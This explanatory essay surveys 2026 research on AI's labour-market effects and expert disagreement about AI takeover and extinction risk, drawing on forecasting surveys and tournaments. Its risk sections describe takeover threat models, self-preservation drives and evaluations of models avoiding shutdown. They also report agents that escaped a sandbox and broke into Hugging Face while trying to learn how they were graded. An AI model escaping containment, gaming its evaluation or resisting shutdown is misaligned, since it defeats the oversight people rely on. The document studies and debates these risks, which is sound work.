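In an analysis dated October 14, 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found no connection in national figures between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. A year earlier, the lab had compared those changes with the ones that followed the arrival of personal computers and the early internet, and Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that they looked much the same.

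Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They cite several other studies with the same finding, including one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag.

Flat total employment is compatible with a 19% shortfall among young workers because the shortfall affects a small share of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among that 57% is roughly 1% of all employment, spread over three and a half years. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in national statistics even if AI had caused all of it.

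Teddy Tawil, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides the participants in this debate into the Alarmed, the Patient and the Excited. All three groups can accept the flat employment totals. Someone who is alarmed can say that firms stop hiring before they start dismissing people, so total employment will be the last figure to change. Someone more patient can say that workers are getting time to adjust, since the technology has left total employment intact for almost four years. A decline can also support both views. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that 18 occupations the government considers exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs between them, shrank by 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while total employment grew by 0.8%. The headline reflects larger losses in particular occupations, such as customer service representatives,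 but a more patient reader can point out that the overall decline across the 18 occupations was small.

Flat employment totals are about equally likely under most of the views economists hold about the long run, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is close to 1. Many economists expect powerful AI to take decades to spread, as electricity did. If they are right, employment in 2026 should look about the same whether or not AI will eventually reduce the demand for labor. The slow spread of technology is a good reason not to panic, but it also makes today's stable employment weak evidence about employment in 2050.

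The payroll gap should change people's views more, but the more convincing they find the interest-rate and education explanations for it, the lower the likelihood ratio they will assign it. Even proof that AI caused the whole gap would not settle the main dispute, which is whether there will later be too little work for everyone. It would show only that AI has displaced some young people, which most optimists can accept.

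### What economists expect

Economists tend to be unsure about AI's effects over the coming decade. Karger and colleagues report that members of the Clark Center's panel of leading US economists agreed that AI will raise productivity, but most were uncertain by how much. Such polls usually ask whether people agree with a statement, so it is hard to tell whether two economists who disagree have different expectations about AI or about the economy.

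Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate the two. They invited 4,866 experts and obtained usable answers from 69 economists and 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organizations. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and the economists among them were younger, less cited and more often European than those who did not take part. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and region, but they could not correct for whatever traits make someone willing to spend eight hours on forecasts.

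Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do as cheaply and reliably as a person by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it.

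They then forecast the economy in each scenario. These are the economists' answers, with medians in every row except the first:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% |

The forecasts in the right-hand column are surprisingly modest for a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. In their written explanations, economists said that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity much. They also mentioned an aging population and shortages of energy and chips. In the rapid scenario, AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 3.5%. No group's forecast came close to the 30% a year that some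 researchers have discussed.

The median forecasts also don't show how worried some economists are. The researchers pooled the economists' full range of forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario and found about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work. The rate is now about 62%, so a drop that large would mean tens of millions of people had left the labor force.

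These forecasts make Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, look like an outlier. In 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The economists' median unemployment forecast for 2030 is 6% even if AI progress is rapid, so even if they came to expect such progress, they would still have to change their minds about how the economy reacts before they agreed with Amodei.

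The company's own research is less definite. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which works through scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. The paper does not contradict Amodei, because its scenarios include the outcome he warns could happen. But a reader who knew only his warning would get a much narrower idea of what people at Anthropic consider possible.

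### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Amodei's case suggests that people can disagree about the economics even when they have the same AI in mind. The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded the opposite, in a line Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

Acemoglu, who expects very little extra growth from AI, estimates the effect of AI that can do a limited set of tasks, many of them of little value. The theoretical models that allow explosive growth assume AI that can do scientific research as well as produce goods. The two sides might agree about the economics if they made the same assumptions about what AI can do.

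Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim with a variance decomposition, a way of dividing the total spread in a set of forecasts among its sources. Imagine drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then one of the growth rates that this economist considers possible. The result will vary because the scenarios differ, because the economists differ and because each economist is unsure. To do the calculation, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one:

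| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for more than 50 times as much of the spread as disagreement about its progress. For participation in 2050, it accounts for about 200 times as much. Marginal Revolution quotes 5.2% as the share due to disagreement about AI capabilities, but that figure is the sum of the last two rows for growth, and most of it is individual uncertainty. The top row has by far the largest share. A typical economist in this survey is better described as openly unsure than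 as a member of a confident camp.

Economists disagree about how fast AI will improve, even though the 0.3% makes it look as if they agree. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement hardly affects the result because they do not expect it to matter much which scenario occurs.

The middle half of the economists' answers about the probability of rapid progress runs from roughly 7% to 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, two economists at the ends of that range who agree on everything else differ by 0.13 points in their overall growth forecasts. A typical difference of opinion about the probability is about 10 percentage points, which changes the growth forecast by 0.1 points. Squaring that gives a variance of about 0.01, compared with a total variance of about 2.2 (the square of the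 forecasts' standard deviation, 1.5 points). Disagreement about the probability therefore accounts for a little under half a percent of the total variance, close to the 0.3% the researchers found.

If every economist added nine points to their growth forecast for the rapid scenario and changed nothing else, rapid progress would add ten points to growth instead of one. The contribution from disagreement about AI would then be about a hundred times larger, rising from 0.3 to roughly 30 on the original scale, while the contribution from disagreement about effects would stay at 16.1. The forecasts would now seem to prove Cunningham right, even though the economists' opinions about AI had not changed.

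Views about AI progress affect economic forecasts much more among people who expect rapid progress to bring explosive growth than among those who expect it to have little economic effect. The decomposition therefore does not show that these views are unimportant in general. Karger and colleagues also compared their respondents with the February 2026 respondents to LEAP, a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The LEAP respondents thought rapid progress more likely but made nearly the same economic forecasts, perhaps for the same reason.

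But this only partly defends Cunningham's claim. If one person expects growth of 3.3% from AI that outperforms people at nearly everything and another expects 30% from the same AI, they disagree about economics. Cunningham would have to show that they are picturing different AIs.

Karger and colleagues concede that this is possible. Each scenario combines office work, research and robotics, so two people could choose the rapid scenario while imagining quite different machines, and the calculation would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. "Rapid" also has no upper limit, so one economist might imagine AI that barely qualifies and another AI that goes far beyond the description. The researchers think these problems are small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in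 thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past experience, and that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios is another weakness, because economists disagreed a lot about which was more likely. But growth differs by only 0.6 points between them. A rough calculation like the one above suggests that this disagreement accounts for 1% or 2% of the total spread, which is several times the published 0.3% but still far below 16.1%.

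In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), Cunningham has since admitted to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can do. On reflection, Cunningham concluded that "things would go bananas". If a specialist can overlook that question for two years, some survey respondents may have read the description of the rapid scenario but forecast the effects of a less capable AI, such as a very good chatbot. A follow-up survey could test this by asking the same economists what would happen if machines could do every job, including research and building more machines, for less than it costs to feed a person. If their growth forecasts jumped, much of the apparent disagreement about economics would be a disagreement about AI. If they still forecast 3% or 4%, a failure of imagination would not explain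 their answers.

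## What do AI researchers disagree about when they disagree about risk?

AI researchers who argue about risk often have different AIs in mind, which may also be why economists forecast different futures for the same scenario. But the researchers would still disagree if they all pictured the same system, because they have different views of what it would try to do and whether people could stop it. Severin Field cites estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI that range from less than 1% (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

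### The worried researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are among the most pessimistic. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at practically every mental task. They argue that developers can't choose what goals an AI ends up with, because they train modern AIs rather than writing them line by line. In their view, a superintelligence with almost any goal other than the one its developers intended would have a use for the resources that keep people alive. *The Problem*, a statement from their institute, treats extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development.

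Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, describes AIs as new beings that will soon be much smarter than people, according to *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In November 2026 Hinton added that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is also worried, but in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* he proposed a design that might help, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without having goals of its own.

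Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in a Toronto lecture that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is roughly even if development continues as fast as possible.

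A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three if nobody slows down. He doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Slowing down halfway would also be hard, because other countries could steal the models or the methods for building them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he therefore wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms now.

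### The skeptics

Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, and Park (2026) reports his reasons in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*. He said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, and that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough. He expects progress to come gradually in many fields, so no system could suddenly overpower everyone. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet aircraft.

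The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more elaborate alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, that controlling it requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

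Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many things have to happen between an AI becoming more capable and society changing, which gives people many chances to intervene. In their view, both the benefits and the risks come when people deploy AI, not when a lab develops it. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, however good an AI is at designing drugs, somebody still has to test them on people.

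Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed part of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. This is a substantial concession, because they had previously argued that the risks lay in deployment. They still think the rest of their view has held up.

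### Where each critic leaves the argument

Worried researchers often present their case as a series of steps, as Joe Carlsmith did in a 2022 talk on AI systems that seek power. A basic version has four:

1. Very capable AI systems arrive.
2. They pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. Safeguards fail to stop them.
4. The damage is irreversible.

A critic can avoid the conclusion by doubting just one of these steps. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, doubts the first. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that talk of it does harm when it dominates public debate.

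LeCun only partly rejects the argument at this point. He criticizes today's language models, but his new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build something better. He also exempts mathematics and software from his criticism, which is a big exception because AI research consists largely of both. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that it will do so inside the labs, where no hospital board or regulator slows its adoption.

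Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become far more advanced, but they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They also argue that learning about the real world takes time. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand their tests only slowly. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and it sees no reason to assume that machines will never learn from so little experience. This seems right about what is possible, but it gives no indication of when a machine will learn that quickly.

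Both sides expect progress to be continuous. The AI Futures Project compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". LeCun's argument therefore needs progress to be not only continuous but slow enough for safeguards to keep up. Koçak and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they compared LeCun's podcast arguments with Yampolskiy's. They found that four of the pair's other disagreements would disappear if the two agreed about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

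An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the second step from the third. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Many people in AI safety saw this as a failure of the agents' goals, but LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes.

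LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents. But nobody had asked them to attack another company, and this is close to the second step, in which a system pursues its assigned task by means nobody wanted. His explanation therefore supports the view that safeguards can succeed more strongly than the view that AI will pursue only the goals we intend.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree mainly with the third step. They agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but unlike LeCun, they don't consider the problem solved, because more capable agents will need better controls. They think companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on giving them better goals. Christiano also criticizes the labs' weak security and immature oversight, but he and they disagree about whether companies can fix these weaknesses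 in time.

At the fourth step, LeCun expects people to recover from whatever goes wrong. In the podcast interview he argued that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead for long, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from the recent incidents because the agents were caught while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. These early warnings help only if somebody acts on them, and Christiano's argument about theft is a reason to fear that the labs won't.

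### Multiplying the steps

People can disagree moderately about each step and still end up with very different totals. Here are two invented researchers, Carla and Dev. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

| Step | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable systems arrive | 90% | 60% |
| They pursue unintended goals | 60% | 30% |
| Safeguards fail | 60% | 25% |
| The damage is irreversible | 80% | 40% |
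| **All four** | **26%** | **1.8%** |

Dev doesn't consider any step especially unlikely, and Dev and Carla never differ by more than 40 percentage points on one step. But Carla's total is more than 14 times Dev's. Changing Dev's mind about a single step wouldn't narrow the gap much. If Dev adopted Carla's estimate for the arrival of capable systems and changed nothing else, Dev's total would rise only from 1.8% to 2.7%. This may be one reason rapid progress in AI has not brought the camps together.

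Christiano's numbers for the coming year can be read in the same way. A one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives and a 10% risk of takeover imply a probability of about 30% for the remaining steps together, assuming that only a superintelligence could take over. That probability should be higher if nobody slows down, because he thinks the risk of takeover would then be well above 10%.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid only if people estimate each step while imagining that the earlier ones have happened, which is difficult. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case the last three steps each have a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. If someone asks about the steps separately, you'll say 50% for each, and multiplying these as if the steps were independent gives 12.5%. But all three happen 73% of the time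 in the hard case and almost never in the easy case, so the right answer is about 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

Dependence can also reduce the risk. If misbehaving systems frighten governments into imposing better safeguards, trouble at the second step makes trouble at the third less likely. Dev could reasonably justify the 25% this way.

The other objection is that the four steps describe only one route to disaster. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also lists the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical or nuclear attacks, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Hinton counts misuse by criminals and other bad actors as one of three kinds of harm, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give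 anyone, since it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks people who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly concluded that there is no existential risk. If Dev gave deliberate misuse even a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would be a bigger worry than the 1.8% chance from all four steps.

A pessimist can also turn the calculation around and list the things that have to go right. Perhaps labs must secure their models, notice bad behavior, understand its cause, agree to slow down and find a fix. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only 33%. How someone divides up the problem can therefore affect the answer as much as what they believe about AI. The steps are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a reliable estimate.

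### Which steps divide researchers most

Field's survey of AI experts included statements that correspond roughly to the first three steps. These are the average levels of agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 2.57 |
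| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 1.29 |

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The groups disagree much more about how soon AGI will come and whether people could switch it off than about whether it would have goals of its own. This fits the positions above, in which the skeptics argue mostly about capability and safeguards.

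But the right-hand column comes from very few people. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and every average Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. The academics' averages are more reliable, but it is risky to treat them as the opinion of the whole field, because the response rate was so low and people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

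Field's best-known finding is that most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, one of the ideas behind the worry. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the safety literature better tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

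Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it, which may be true of some respondents, though the evidence is weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence tended to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most were unfamiliar with the term for the theory that predicts them.

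In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, then repeated the questions. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect. People can learn only a little about AI safety from a passage that takes under five minutes to read, so this result doesn't refute Field's explanation, but it doesn't support the hope that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments. Safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge, and knew less than other respondents about some of the harder concepts in machine learning.

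Koçak and colleagues' analysis of the Lex Fridman podcast, first released in December 2025, has a different weakness, which is that the guests had already made up their minds and wanted to explain their views. It includes 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, from episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. Claims about current facts make up about 39% of the premises in the opposing arguments and forecasts only 11%, but forecasts account for more of the root disagreements (26%, compared with 19% for claims about current facts).

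The most common pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers made, is that a superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. Ten optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that AI will lack the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it, whereas animals got their drives from evolution. Koçak and colleagues summarize this as a dispute between "design" and "emergence". Developers can anticipate behavior they design, but if the behavior emerges from training, they may discover it only afterward.

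### What the numbers count

The LEAP survey asked about catastrophe between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines it as an event in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
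| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The risk is about five times higher in the rapid scenario, a much larger change than Dev's. This may be because both optimistic and pessimistic experts expected the first step to make the third more likely, saying that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

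The median expert may well be far less worried than Christiano, but comparing these figures with his isn't enough to show that, because they cover different outcomes. An AI takeover that left everybody alive would count toward Christiano's estimate but not LEAP's. A pandemic that terrorists created with an AI's help might count toward LEAP's, depending on how directly the AI had to cause it, but it wouldn't be a takeover. Christiano also assumes that development continues at full speed, and he gives even odds over three years rather than the rest of the century.

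Converting one figure into the other requires information that forecasters rarely report. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 20% chance of taking over this century, that half of all takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and that AI has a 3% chance of causing that many deaths without taking over. This person's answer to LEAP's question is 13%. A second person who gives the same 20% and 3% but expects nearly all takeovers to be bloodless would answer about 3%. The two would give the same answer in a survey about takeover but very different answers in LEAP's.

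Some outcomes include others, which limits the answers a person can consistently give. Anyone who gives sudden extinction from AI a 5% chance must give at least a 5% chance to AI killing a tenth of humanity. But a high probability of a small disaster does not imply a high probability of a large one. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put this at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been far less worried than experts about human extinction. A person can expect AI to cause serious accidents and also expect people to stop them from growing into something worse.

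Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities. They describe their forecast as the median outcome, meaning that things are as likely to turn out more extreme as less. Christiano, who puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, also thinks the next year will most likely pass without one. Both forecasts for that year could be right, and they would still disagree about whether the labs should stop.

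## What happens when opposed experts are paid to argue the question out?

People who argue about AI risk in essays and on podcasts have little to gain from persuading each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to change that by offering cash for persuasive arguments. The next year it paid a smaller group to look for the reasons they disagreed. The two sides stayed far apart both times, but the second study shows much more clearly where they differ.

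### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. The organizers asked for new forecasts and explanations at every stage, and participants wrote more than five million words.

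Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash. The organizers also tried bonuses for people who both argued persuasively and predicted other participants' forecasts well. A prize for accuracy would have been useless for the main questions, because nobody could collect it before 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already given slow feedback as a reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly.

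These are the median forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The change is statistically significant by a standard test, but that test assumes that participants made their forecasts independently, and these participants had been arguing with each other for months. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organizers, called persuasion "largely a wash". He also thinks the news may have reassured the experts.

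Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not simply give high estimates for every risk. Scientists can estimate natural risk from millions of years of data, but they have no such record for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially when no result would soon embarrass them. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. Karger gave a more innocent explanation in the interview, which is that someone who expects a flat line and someone who expects an exponential curve will predict much the same thing for the first few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy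 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, which is better evidence of bias.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one said they often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time it was hard to remember the question, and that they had about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that many participants had met the arguments about AI before, or could absorb them in a few months while working on dozens of other questions.

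### Eight weeks with 22 people

The institute's next study, designed partly to answer these complaints, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find or test what divides them. Rosenberg and colleagues invited 11 skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their view. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who had studied the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

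The study ran through April and May 2023. Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week, so their pay didn't depend on winning an argument or giving way. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The skeptics also had a reading list on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

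| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Highest skeptic | 3% | 2% |
| Lowest concerned participant | 4% | 2.4% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Even this movement owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said policymakers and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, a change they would have noticed without the study. Only one cited something that seems to have been learned through debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

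The researchers considered four explanations for the lack of agreement. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the more distant future, or held different views of how the world works.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the study, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. Their accounts of the other side's case were close to what that side had written. Both groups reported, for example, that the skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to give an AI safe goals. The skeptics also attributed to the concerned group the argument that a terrible outcome deserves caution even if it's unlikely, though the concerned group rarely chose it.

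This is decent evidence that simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call it "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can summarize an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours of discussion would have worked where 50 to 100 had failed. Nothing in the results suggests that it would have, but nobody has tried it.

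### How to score a crux

If the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, learning what happened should bring their views closer together. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four more, some of which were more careful versions of the quick ones.

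For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers worked out what each person should think if it didn't happen. They illustrate a good crux with these numbers:

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
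| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The last two rows have to average back to the first, with each weighted by how likely it is:

*Concerned participant: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%*

*Skeptic: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%*

If they didn't, something would be wrong with the starting view, because a person who expects tomorrow's news to raise their estimate on average should raise it today. A good crux is therefore a question whose answer could change your estimate a lot, with a reasonable chance of each answer and no expected change in either direction on average. The event in the concerned participant's column would be good news, such as a breakthrough in AI safety, and the one in the skeptic's column would be bad news.

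The researchers score a crux by how much uncertainty its answer should remove. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is:

*−[p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p)]*

This measure of uncertainty is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. With natural logarithms, the concerned participant's uncertainty is 0.562 now and would average 0.533 once the answer is known, a reduction of just over 5%. The skeptic's would fall from 0.056 to an average of 0.051, a reduction of just over 9%. Learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all uncertainty and so score 100%. The skeptic's crux would move the skeptic by fewer percentage points, but it scores higher because the score is a share of initial uncertainty, and someone at 1% starts with much less.

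These scores are close to what the median member of each group got from their own best crux. They measure how much one person would learn, not whether two people would end up closer together.

### Why the best cruxes close so little of the gap

The researchers matched every skeptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much each crux should narrow the gap within each pair. The best crux for 49 of the pairs was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

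The pair with the median result on this question was a skeptic and a concerned participant whom the researchers call Blake and Yael:

| Chance of catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. The researchers combined these into a 22% chance. The gap should then average about 21.7 points, which is one point, or a little under 5%, less than it is now. (Their own logarithmic measure gives 5.35%.)

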